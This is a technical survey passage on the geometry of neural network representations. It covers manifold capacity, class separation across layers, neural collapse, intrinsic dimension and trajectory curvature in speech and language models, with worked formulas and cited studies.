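Manifold capacity extends Cover's count from single points to class manifolds. Every point in a class manifold must get the same label, so *P* classes have 2^*P* possible labellings, however many points each contains. The capacity, α, is the largest number of classes per dimension at which a hyperplane can typically separate a random labelling. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, describe it as a sharp threshold. In a large layer with *N* dimensions, the probability of separation falls from near 1 to near 0 as the number of classes passes α*N*.

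Cover's theorem gives the upper and lower limits of the capacity. If every class shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2, the highest value possible for random labellings. If the classes have no structure, a hyperplane must separate all their points individually. *P* classes of *M* points each then need about *PM*/2 dimensions, so the capacity is 2/*M*. For 50 words with 20 recordings each, the capacity can range from 0.1, where the words need 500 dimensions, to 2, where they need only 25.

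### The random-projection test

*Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents the current form of the theory, GLUE. Earlier versions assumed random labels and Gaussian correlations between the manifolds. GLUE drops both assumptions, and on recordings from animal and human brains, its predicted capacities matched simulated ones much better than the older formula's did.

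The central quantity is the critical dimension, N_crit. To measure it directly, a researcher takes *P* classes that are separable in the full layer, chooses a labelling, projects all the points onto *n* random directions, and checks whether a hyperplane through the origin still separates them. Repeating this with new labellings and directions gives a probability of separation for each *n*. N_crit is the smallest *n* for which this probability is at least 0.5, and the capacity is *P*/N_crit. If the classes remain separable after projection to very few dimensions, they must be well separated in the original layer.

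The theory replaces these repeated trials with a calculation. We draw a random vector *t* from a standard normal distribution, choose a labelling, and reverse the sign of every point in the negative classes. All weighted sums of the resulting points, with non-negative weights, form a cone. We find the point of the cone closest to *t* and record its squared length. N_crit is the average of this squared length over many draws.

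This works because a separating weight vector must give every sign-adjusted point a positive score, and a larger cone leaves fewer directions that do so. Suppose the classes are 50 single points at right angles to each other. In each draw, *t* has a positive component along about half of them, so the average squared length is 50 × ½ = 25. This agrees with Cover's theorem, under which a hyperplane in 25 dimensions can separate half of the labellings of 50 points.

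### Radius, dimension and utility

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, write the critical dimension as

N_crit = *P* × *D* / [Ψ × (1 + *R*⁻²)].

*P* is the number of classes. The other three symbols depend on the anchor points, which are the points in each class that contribute to the closest point of the cone. They resemble support vectors, the points that determine a maximum-margin boundary. A class's centre is the average of its anchor points, and their deviations from that centre describe its spread.

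The effective dimension, *D*, is roughly the number of directions in which a class spreads. The effective radius, *R*, is the size of a class's deviations from its centre, relative to the length of the centre vector. The effective utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when classes have shrunk more than separation requires.

Let *a* be N_crit, let *b* be the average squared length of *t*'s projection onto the deviations alone, and let *c* be a version of this average that gets smaller when the centres are long compared with the deviations. Then *D* = *b*/*P*, *R*² = *c*/(*b* − *c*) and Ψ = *c*/*a*. When we substitute these into the formula, everything cancels except *a*, so the formula is true by definition. It divides up the critical dimension in a useful way, but it can't show that a smaller radius caused a layer's classes to become separable.

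Suppose *P* = 50, *D* = 10 and Ψ = 1. If *R* = 1, the formula gives 500/2 = 250 dimensions. If *R* = 0.5, it gives 500/5 = 100. Halving the radius raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5 classes per dimension. Halving *D* instead, with *R* at 1, gives 125 dimensions.

Classes that spread in more directions are harder to separate because each direction restricts the probe. If the weight vector points partly along such a direction, the probe's score varies within the class, and some members may cross the boundary. When the radius is very large, the weight vector has to avoid nearly all of these directions, and the formula approaches *P* × *D*, or 500 dimensions in the example. When the radius is small, scores can vary somewhat without members crossing the boundary because the class centres are far from it.

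Ψ can't stay at 1 as the classes shrink. At *R* = 0.1 the formula with Ψ = 1 gives only 5 dimensions, although even 50 single points need 25. An older formula for ball-shaped classes shows how large the correction can be. Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, give it as an integral, which works out to

N_crit/*P* = [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)] / (1 + *R*²), with κ = *R*√*D*,

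where Φ and φ are the normal distribution function and density. The table applies both formulas to 50 classes with *D* = 10.

| Radius *R* | Dimensions if Ψ = 1 | Dimensions for ball-shaped classes | Implied Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 275 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 139 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Shrinking the classes from *R* = 1 to *R* = 0.5 saves 136 dimensions, but shrinking them from *R* = 0.1 to single points saves only 15.

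### Correlation between classes

The positions of the classes relative to each other also matter. Suppose the centres for "bat" and "pat" are much closer to each other than to the centre for "elephant". A random labelling puts "bat" and "pat" on opposite sides half the time, and the boundary must then pass through the narrow gap between them. Correlated centres therefore usually lower the capacity. In GLUE, this effect appears in the radius, which falls as the centres move apart.

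Classes are easier to separate when their directions of spread are correlated. If changing the speaker shifts all 50 words along the same 10 directions, a probe can ignore those directions for every word. The words then behave like single points in the remaining dimensions, so separating them takes at most about 35 dimensions, 10 for the shared spread and 25 for the points. Ball-shaped classes of radius 1 that each spread in 10 unrelated directions need 275.

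Capacity can rise without a drop in the correlation between class centres. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2024) compared image networks with the same architecture but different training. Correlation between centres rose with depth, but capacity also rose because the manifolds' radius and dimension fell. In the later layers, networks trained with class labels had smaller class manifolds and higher capacity than networks trained without labels. Self-supervised speech models also train without class labels, so their classes may be less compact than those of a supervised recogniser.

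### What happens in speech networks

Stephenson and colleagues were the first to apply manifold capacity to audio. They studied two kinds of speech recogniser, both older than the self-supervised models in wide use today. One was a convolutional network that identified the word in the middle of a two-second clip, using a picture of the clip's frequencies over time. Its training data covered 793 words and 433 speakers. The other, Deep Speech 2, has two convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers that carry information along the recording. It learned to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks letter by letter, without labels for whole words.

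The analysis of the convolutional network used 50 word manifolds, each with recordings of 50 speakers saying the word, and 50 speaker manifolds, each with one speaker saying 50 words. The analysis of Deep Speech 2 used 50 classes with 20 examples each. The controls were the same measurements on untrained networks and on a copy of the convolutional network trained to recognise speakers.

| Manifolds | Capacity in deeper layers after training | Geometry |
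|---|---|---|
| Words, word-trained network | Rose strongly, especially in the last layer | Smaller radius and dimension, less correlated centres |
| Words, Deep Speech 2 | Rose modestly | Smaller radius and dimension, less correlated centres |
| Phonemes and parts of speech, Deep Speech 2 | Rose, but phonemes less than words | Smaller radius and dimension |
| Speakers, both networks | Fell | Higher dimension, unchanged radius, less correlated centres |

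Word capacity did not rise in the untrained networks or in the speaker-trained network. In the speaker-trained network, speaker capacity rose instead. The same architecture can therefore separate words or speakers, depending on its training. A version trained on both tasks separated both words and speakers, but less well than networks trained on one task.

In Deep Speech 2, phoneme capacity began to rise only after the second convolutional layer. In the final layers, words were much more separable than phonemes, mainly because word manifolds had a lower dimension. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the network may need to abstract away from phonemes and letters, for example to deal with silent letters. The choice of recordings may also have contributed to the difference, because several of the 23 words compared, such as "greasy", "oily" and "suit", come from two sentences that every speaker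 in the corpus reads aloud. Many examples of these words therefore had the same surrounding speech, while the same phoneme occurred in many different words.

The speaker result shows how higher dimension can make classes harder for a linear probe to separate. The radius of the speaker manifolds did not change and their centres became less correlated, which should have helped, but the manifolds spread in more directions. We would expect this if the network moves different words apart, because each speaker's manifold contains many words. Capacity, like a linear probe's score, can fall without any loss of information, although Stephenson and colleagues describe the fall here as a loss of speaker information. Capacity declined across most layers of the word-trained network, but only in the recurrent layers of Deep Speech 2.

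Low dimension helps a linear probe only if it is the dimension within each class. Stephenson and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, an estimate of effective rank, for the whole representation. The ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Ten equal variances give 10, and a single dominant variance gives about 1. During training, this total dimension rose while the dimension of the word manifolds fell, so the network was compressing each word and spreading the words over more directions.

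The result also depends on which frames the researcher uses. When Stephenson and colleagues measured random projections of Deep Speech 2's activations over the whole clip, the relative capacity for words was 1.4, where 1 is the value for unstructured classes. At the best single time step it was 3.6. With 20 examples per word, these values correspond to about 360 and 140 dimensions needed to separate the 50 words, compared with 500 for unstructured classes. Capacity was lowest at time steps far from the word. Reading the whole clip therefore exposes a probe to much variation that it could avoid at the right time step.

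Two checks support the capacity measurements. When Stephenson and colleagues shuffled the labels, capacity fell to near the minimum, so the high values reflected real class structure. They also trained linear classifiers on 80% of Deep Speech 2's word and speaker data and tested them on the rest. Accuracy followed the same trends across layers as capacity. Researchers also look for the layers of newer speech models where phonemes and speakers are easiest to read, but they mostly use ordinary probes.

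### Language models separate hidden words and mix visible ones

A similar study of language models, *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020), shows that capacity can rise or fall in the same network, depending on which vectors we examine. Mamou and colleagues studied BERT, which learns by predicting words that a placeholder has replaced, and four related models. They built manifolds for 80 words, 33 parts of speech and several other categories, with 50 examples of each.

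At the placeholder, capacity for words and parts of speech rose with depth, while radius, dimension and correlation between centres fell. Words in the speech networks showed the same pattern. In both cases, the network has to infer the word from indirect evidence.

When the word was visible, the trends reversed. The embedding layer, which comes before the first transformer layer, gives each word a distinctive vector, so word capacity was highest there. Later layers added information from the rest of the sentence, which spread out the examples of each word and lowered word capacity. Capacity for parts of speech also fell, but less steeply.

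Context can also make visible words easier to classify. Mamou and colleagues repeated the test with words that can be at least three parts of speech, so the word alone doesn't determine the label. For these words, part-of-speech capacity rose with depth to a peak in the middle layers. Fine-tuning BERT on part-of-speech labels also made capacity rise across the layers for ordinary visible words.

### When capacity and a probe's score disagree

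Capacity is usually averaged over all labellings of the classes, but a probe has to solve only one task. Suppose the centres of 50 phonemes are evenly spaced around a circle in a two-dimensional layer. A 50-way linear probe can identify every phoneme by choosing the centre that best matches the direction of the input. But a two-way linear probe divides the layer with a single line, which by Cover's formula can produce only 2,452 of the roughly 10¹⁵ ways to split the phonemes into two groups.

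GLUE lets researchers restrict the labellings, for example to one class against all the others. The capacity measurement then more closely resembles a typical probing task, but its value depends on which labellings are used, and the maximum of 2 for random labellings no longer applies. Capacities from studies that use different sets of labellings are not directly comparable.

A probe also has access to every dimension and can search for the best boundary, whereas capacity reflects how separable the classes remain in random subspaces. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (Hu, Temiz and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about brain recordings, where capacity reflects how many randomly chosen neurons are needed to separate the classes. Suppose one unit out of 1,000 identifies the class and the others carry only noise. A probe with enough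 training data can find that unit, but a random sample of 100 units misses it nine times out of ten.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between capacity and the margin. The margin depends on the few points closest to the best boundary in the full layer, so a single unusual recording can change it greatly. Capacity averages over many boundaries and is less sensitive to any one boundary. One layer can therefore have the wider margin while another has the higher capacity.

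Researchers also have to make the classes separable before they can apply the test. Chou and colleagues (2026) took 50 points from each class, analysed the classes in pairs, and preprocessed the vectors so that they were separable at the start. Their measures help predict how well image models transfer to new classes. But the measures describe the preprocessed vectors, not the original ones that an ordinary probe reads.

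High capacity doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new points, because twenty recordings can't include every way of saying a word. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a recent theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung of how geometry affects generalisation, which is a separate problem from capacity.

The amount of training data can reverse the ranking of layers by probe accuracy. Liu and colleagues had found that part-of-speech accuracy rises with depth in BERT, but Mamou and colleagues found that capacity falls with depth for visible words. When Mamou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 80% of the data, the classifiers correctly recognised more examples in later layers, as Liu and colleagues had reported, but with 10% they recognised fewer.

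Mamou and colleagues attribute the conflict to two changes in the later layers. The different uses of a single word move apart, which helps a probe trained on enough examples of that word. The representation as a whole also becomes more tangled, which lowers capacity. A probe trained on only a few labelled examples benefits less from the separation within each word and is hurt more by the overall tangling. In this experiment, capacity therefore predicted the trend across layers only when training data was scarce.

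## Does class separation grow with every layer?

The first layer-by-layer measurements suggested that class separation does grow with every layer. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to the vector it receives. A linear probe mislabelled 94% of held-out images after the first block, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last. The error rose only once, by one percentage point at the eighth block. In Inception v3, which classifies the same images, 17 probes improved about as smoothly with depth.

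Part of this improvement could come from the growing size of the layers. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the output of one filter) over the image, so the probe received 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error fell by 63 points between the first and last blocks, and 53 of those points came from steps that left the number of channels unchanged.

The network's final layer is a linear classifier, so the cross-entropy loss pushes the layer below it to produce vectors that flat boundaries can divide by class. The loss doesn't require every earlier layer to contribute, and Alain and Bengio were surprised that separation grew so steadily from layer to layer. They also built an exception, a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. It learned to classify handwritten digits, but probes could read no useful signal from the bypassed half.

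### A constant rate of separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, proposed that each layer of a trained classifier reduces the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, by the same proportion. Their measure is

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

SS_w is the covariance of the points around their class means, and SS_b is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts SS_b only along directions in which the class means differ. For two classes of equal size, D is the variance within the classes along the line joining their means, divided by the square of half the distance between the means. In the first section's example of three "yes" and three "no" vectors, that variance is 2/9 and the means are 3 apart, so D is about 0.1.

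The law is D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀, where *l* is the number of layers the data has passed through and ρ is a constant below 1. In a 20-layer network trained on small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and was about 2% of its starting value after 19 layers. He and Su trained nine such networks, each with 4, 8 or 20 layers and one of three optimisation methods. In all nine, the correlation between log D and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger.

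The law holds only under narrow conditions. He and Su measured D on training data, and in the 20-layer network the pattern emerged only after about 100 passes over that data. Before training, D may increase with depth. The law did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations across a batch of examples. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it did not seem to hold for BERT. Adding layers did not always lower the final D, because ρ can move closer to 1. On the clothing pictures, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones.

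D also differs from linear separability. Suppose one class has points at (*t*, *t*) and the other at (*t* + 1, *t*), for every whole number *t* from −5 to 5. The line *x* − *y* = 0.5 separates them, but D is 40. Replacing *x* with *x* − *y* lowers D to 0, even though this linear map is invertible and so doesn't change whether a line can separate the classes.

Spread can fall steadily without a nonlinearity, although He and Su considered nonlinearity crucial to their law. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that their measure of separation also improved at a steady rate in networks without activation functions. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, training changes each weight matrix only within a small subspace, with at most twice as many dimensions as there are classes. Every layer except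 the last multiplies all other directions by the same small number. If each layer preserves the directions that distinguish the classes and shrinks the others by 10%, the variance in those others falls by 19% per layer. Their analysis of separation assumes that the training inputs are at right angles to each other. A linear probe can already separate such inputs under any labelling, so the layers concentrate the classes without making any new boundary possible.

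Layers can also contribute unequally to class separation. *A spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* places networks on a diagram with noise and nonlinearity as its axes. In one region, every layer contributes equally, while in others the shallow layers or the deep layers contribute more.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three architectures and seven datasets, and continued training after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly. In the last layer before the classifier, the points of each class converged towards their mean. The class means became equally distant from the overall mean and from each other. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the directions from the overall mean to the class means,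 so the network ended up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean.

With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(*C* − 1), which gives the widest equal spacing possible. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes this arrangement as provably optimal for standard supervised objectives. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its requirements, which include training well beyond zero error and having at most one more class than there are dimensions. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens and usually have only a few thousand dimensions, so they can't reach the exact arrangement.

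Collapse makes the trained classes as easy as possible for a linear probe to separate, because each class manifold shrinks almost to a point. It also makes properties that vary within a class harder to read. If a word recogniser mapped every "yes" to the same point, no probe could identify the speaker. Real networks only approach this limit, so some of the variation survives.

### Late layers can hurt new classes

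In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) showed that many classifiers have more layers than they need to separate their classes. They trained a linear probe on each layer and recorded the first layer where the probe's accuracy passed 95% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Total layers | Layer reached, CIFAR-10 | Layer reached, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | 4 | not listed |
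| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers the tunnel. In VGG-19's tunnel, each class contracted and the class centres moved apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, fell to about the number of classes. Resetting the tunnel's weights to their starting values still badly damaged the network's performance.

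Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these out-of-distribution classes fell across the tunnel's layers, as did the rank, and the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel. Directions too weak to count towards the rank may still distinguish the new classes, but they would be hard to use in a probe with limited weights.

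Networks trained on more classes used more layers to build separable representations, so their tunnels started later. This may be why Alain and Bengio saw steady improvement up to the last block of ResNet-50, which had 1,000 classes to separate. Making the MLP deeper only lengthened its tunnel, which always began at the fourth layer. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause of the tunnel effect.

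More recent work on transformers also points to the difference between the training task and the probing task. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed pretrained vision transformers on a range of image classification benchmarks. They concluded that deeper layers did worse mainly because of distribution shift between the pretraining data and the probe's data.

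### Dimension rises before it falls

Class separation can improve across layers while other geometric properties, such as intrinsic dimension, reverse their trend. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of parameters that can describe where the points in a layer lie. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if it winds through a 768-dimensional space.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly at a local scale in *d* dimensions, the share of points with a ratio below μ is 1 − μ^(−*d*). Half of the ratios are therefore below 2^(1/*d*), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. Ratios closer to 1 give a higher estimate of *d*.

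*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) found that estimated intrinsic dimension first increased with depth and then fell in the final layers. Networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify test images more accurately. Neither untrained networks nor networks trained on random labels showed these results, so depth alone does not produce them.

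Language models have a similar profile. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with layers of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the peak lies in the middle-to-deep layers and is visible early in training.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that the true intrinsic dimension cannot grow from one layer to the next, so the rise can't be a real increase in dimension. For example, if a layer's inputs lie on a curve, its outputs can form at most a curve. But the layer may fold the curve so tightly that, in a finite sample, each point's nearest neighbours are arranged as they would be on a surface. The estimate, like a probe's score, can therefore rise because the layer has rearranged its input.

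The rise is also consistent with growing class separation, because these estimates cover the points of all classes together. Distances between points can also change much later than probe scores. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) tracked clusters of images in ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The images formed a single cloud at layer 34. They had split into two clusters, animals and objects, by layer 97, and clusters for the individual classes emerged only around layer 140. Clusters form only when class differences dominate the distances between points, but a probe can tell classes apart without that dominance.

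### Networks trained without class labels

A self-supervised network's loss doesn't use class labels, so it doesn't directly train the last layer to separate classes. Doimo also studied Image GPT, which learns to generate images pixel by pixel. Images of the same class were close neighbours in the middle of the network, where the intrinsic dimension reached a minimum.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three language models on a benchmark for text embeddings. At least one intermediate layer beat the final layer on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle. The paper attributes this to middle layers having discarded low-level noise while keeping enough information. The training objective may be another reason. If a model is trained to predict the next word, its final vector has to favour that word, so two passages on the same topic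 may end up far apart if they continue differently. Word probes on the speech model XLS-R also peaked in the middle layers, which fits both explanations.

The part of a layer that researchers probe can matter as much as the layer's depth. A transformer layer contains an attention step and a feedforward step, and most studies probe only the layer's final output. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probing evaluations and found that this output was rarely the best choice in the last layer. For vision models, a good fixed choice was the activation inside the last layer's feedforward step, which on average recovered 42% of the gain from using the best layer and module. For language models, a good fixed choice was a normalisation step at 60% of the network's depth, which recovered 86% on average.

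For vision models, then, the last layer can be a good place to probe if the researcher reads the feedforward activation instead of the block's output. The comparison is not entirely even, though, because the feedforward activation is usually about four times as wide, which gives the probe more dimensions to use.

### Separation that comes and goes during reasoning

A language model runs through its layers again for every token it writes, so class separation in a single layer can change from token to token. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) measured these changes while models worked through logic problems step by step.

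Each problem was a nested expression of true and false values joined by AND, OR and XOR. The main test used 256 expressions, each with 31 operations. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model, got 99.2% of the final answers right when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately. A fixed answer format let Chun and colleagues compare the same moment in every solution. They grouped the activations by whether a chosen operation came out true or false, then measured the manifold capacity of the two groups. Separability in the full layer would mean little, because 256 points in thousands of dimensions can be separated under almost any labeling.

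At layer 20, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote that operation's result, then fell back. It rose again, though less, when a later operation required that result. The accuracy of linear probes stayed above 90% while the model solved the next two operations, even though capacity had dropped close to the random baseline.

Chun and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two other models, and in a task that required checking a description of an applicant against rules. The second rise also remained when they stopped the model from writing out the earlier results as it used them, so it was not just preparation for writing those words. They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use. The timing supports this interpretation but is not causal evidence. It is more certain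 that the same layer can score differently depending on which token the researcher probes.

### Representation and readout learn at different speeds

Separation also changes during training, and a network's accuracy doesn't always show this. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on test data until a sudden improvement much later. Their tasks included addition modulo 113 and combining rearrangements of five objects. They split each network into an encoder, which produces the last hidden representation, and a readout, which is the final linear layer.

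The critical dimension falls as the classes become easier to separate. In these experiments it fell gradually, and depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20% to 80% of the total drop on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before the sudden rise in test accuracy began. The encoder was therefore already learning to separate the classes during that period, while the readout's updates favoured the training examples.

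In a known example of grokking on handwritten digits, however, the representation got worse before the late improvement, as the accuracy of a linear probe fell and the critical dimension rose. The training setup multiplies the starting weights by more than four and uses 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Under standard training, both the delay and the decline disappeared.

When Chou and colleagues trained a network on partly wrong labels, a probe fitted to its representation predicted the correct labels better than the network did. A network's poor accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its classes are poorly separated. These experiments cover only the last hidden layer, so they don't show whether earlier layers improve at the same points in training.

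### Objective or depth?

The objective largely determines which classes the later layers separate. The speech networks in the previous section had the same architecture, but each separated the classes it was trained on, words in one and speakers in the other. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* provides a similar comparison without labels. In its networks, every layer follows a local learning rule with three parts, which predict upcoming activity, keep each unit's activity varied and keep the units from duplicating each other. With the full rule, the accuracy of a linear readout rose with depth and then levelled off. Disabling any part of the rule removed the rise. Without the predictive part, the representation used about 50 dimensions instead of 15, but accuracy still did not rise with depth.

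A deeper network has more layers over which class separation can develop. Even random layers can separate classes to some extent, as Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network showed. But layers beyond what the task requires may only compress the classes further, as they did in Masarczyk and colleagues' MLPs. Separation is therefore most likely to rise towards the last layer when the probe's classes match the training objective, and more likely to peak at an earlier layer when they don't.

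The way a network reaches its full depth also matters. *Growing to See* (2026) compared several ways of adding layers to self-supervised vision transformers during training. In the largest models, one method gave the best classification and image segmentation results across much of the middle of the network, while another gave the best results at the last layer.

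## Are smoother representations easier to probe?

Researchers often describe later layers as smoother, straighter or flatter than earlier ones, and some suggest that this is why linear probes do well there. These words can refer to two different properties. Trajectory curvature is the average angle between successive steps of a representation from one frame or token to the next. Manifold curvature is how much the surface on which the values of a property, such as pitch, lie bends within a layer. Unlike trajectory curvature, it does not depend on the order of the frames.

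### How sharply does a path turn?

Each layer of a speech model turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, which trace a path through the layer's space. The step from one frame to the next is *v*ₜ = *x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ, and the turning angle between two successive steps is

*c*ₜ = arccos[(*v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₊₁) / (|*v*ₜ| |*v*ₜ₊₁|)].

Trajectory curvature is the average of these angles over the recording. It is 0 for a straight path and 3.14 radians (180°) for a path that doubles back at every frame.

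Two reference values help in interpreting the average turning angle. If each step has a random direction, unrelated to the step before, the average is 1.57 radians (90°). If the points themselves are unrelated, it is about 2.09 radians (120°). This is because three successive points form a triangle, whose angles add up to 180°. The angle at the middle point is therefore 60° on average, and the path turns by the remaining 120°. In many dimensions, nearly all such triangles are close to equilateral, so nearly every turn is close to 120°.

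Curvature also depends on how often we sample the path. Twelve evenly spaced points around a circle give turns of 30°, and 24 give 15°.

### Straighter paths in language models

The curvature measure comes from research on vision. Hénaff and colleagues reported in 2019 that human perception straightens sequences of video frames, which could make the next frame easier to predict by extending the line. In 2023, Hosseini and Fedorenko found that trained language models also straighten the paths of sentences. Curvature started near the level for unrelated points and fell until the middle layers. It fell further in models that predicted text better and did not fall in untrained models. The models also predicted the words of a sentence better when its path was straighter in the middle layers.

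*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) looked for the same link at individual tokens. It compared the curvature over the last few tokens with the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so curvature accounted for only about 2% of the variance in entropy.

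They also tested the link by adding 300 small vectors to the activation at each token, one at a time, each a fifth as long as the step to the next token. Curvature and entropy changed together when the added vectors followed the text's own path, most clearly when they lay in the plane of the last two steps. Random vectors and vectors along the main directions of all activations had no reliable effect. This is better evidence than a correlation, but adding a vector in that plane also changes the activation's position, and the prediction may depend on the position rather than the curvature.

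King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. These models made slightly more confident predictions than ordinary models and had similar validation loss. It is not yet known whether such models also do better on other tasks.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that straightening depends on the kind of text. They measured straightening in Gemma 2 27B as the curvature in the first layer minus the curvature in a later one. In ordinary stories, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the tokens reduced it. In another test, they placed 36 common words on a 6-by-6 grid and gave the model random walks from word to neighbouring word. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model learned which words were neighbours, and the paths of new walks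 became straighter.

The pattern did not hold when the prompt was a list of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals. Adding examples straightened the path across the fixed text between question and answer, but not across the answers, even though Hosseini and colleagues analysed only cases that the model got right. In a set of riddles, adding examples made the path across the answers less straight. A language model can therefore make information available for an answer without straightening its path.

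Other work questions whether language models use straight paths to predict at all. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that, in the layer used for prediction, the direction of one step is almost unrelated to the direction of the next. Averages can also hide changes within a text. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) finds that paths straighten briefly at the last word of a sentence.

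### Curvature in speech models

In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) applied the measure to the self-supervised speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, data2vec and UniSpeech. UniSpeech's training combines picking the right sound unit from a set of candidates with predicting units directly. Most of the paper's comparisons use the small versions of the models, which have 12 transformer layers. The researchers measured each layer's geometry on 2,620 utterances from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, and trained their probes on a separate 100-hour part of the corpus.

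Besides curvature, they measured matrix-based entropy, which describes how evenly a recording's frames spread over different directions. If the frame vectors are the rows of a matrix *Z*, the entropy is

*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the *i*-th eigenvalue of *ZZ*ᵀ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Like the participation ratio, the exponential of *E* is a form of effective rank. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda divide *E* by its largest possible value, which is the logarithm of the number of frames or of dimensions, whichever is smaller. For a ten-second recording with 500 frames, a normalised entropy of 0.82 corresponds to about 163 equally strong directions, and 0.75 to about 106. The formula does not subtract the average frame, so a large offset that all frames share also lowers the entropy.

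Their third measure was invariance. They made two distorted copies of each recording by randomly adding noise, shifting the pitch by up to four semitones, changing the volume or masking a stretch of audio. They then computed a loss that is low when a frame's vectors in the two copies are more similar to each other than to the vectors of other frames.

In most of the models, curvature was about 1.4 in the early layers and settled at about 1.2 in the deeper ones. Both values are below 1.57, so successive steps tend to point in similar directions. HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech had almost the same profile, with correlations above 0.96. Curvature in data2vec started highest and fell almost in a straight line to the lowest values of any model. Entropy fell only slightly in most models, from about 0.82 to 0.75, but collapsed near the top of wav2vec 2.0.

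Most models became invariant to the distortions within the first fifth of their layers. WavLM, which is trained on corrupted audio, was more robust than wav2vec 2.0 to most distortions. Both models remained sensitive to time masking, which removes sound rather than distorting it. In wav2vec 2.0, the loss rose from about 1 to 3 over the last two layers, around the depth where entropy collapsed.

Model size affected geometry more than the amount of training data did. The small version of WavLM had much the same geometry whether it was trained on 960 or 94,000 hours of audio, but the large version stayed more curved in its deep layers.

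### Can a decoder for one layer read another?

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda also tested how similar the layers are. For each layer, they trained a decoder to rebuild the recording's mel spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, from that layer's vectors. They then gave each decoder vectors from a different layer and turned the spectrogram it produced back into sound. They scored the sound for spoken content, the speaker's voice, quality and match to the original spectrogram.

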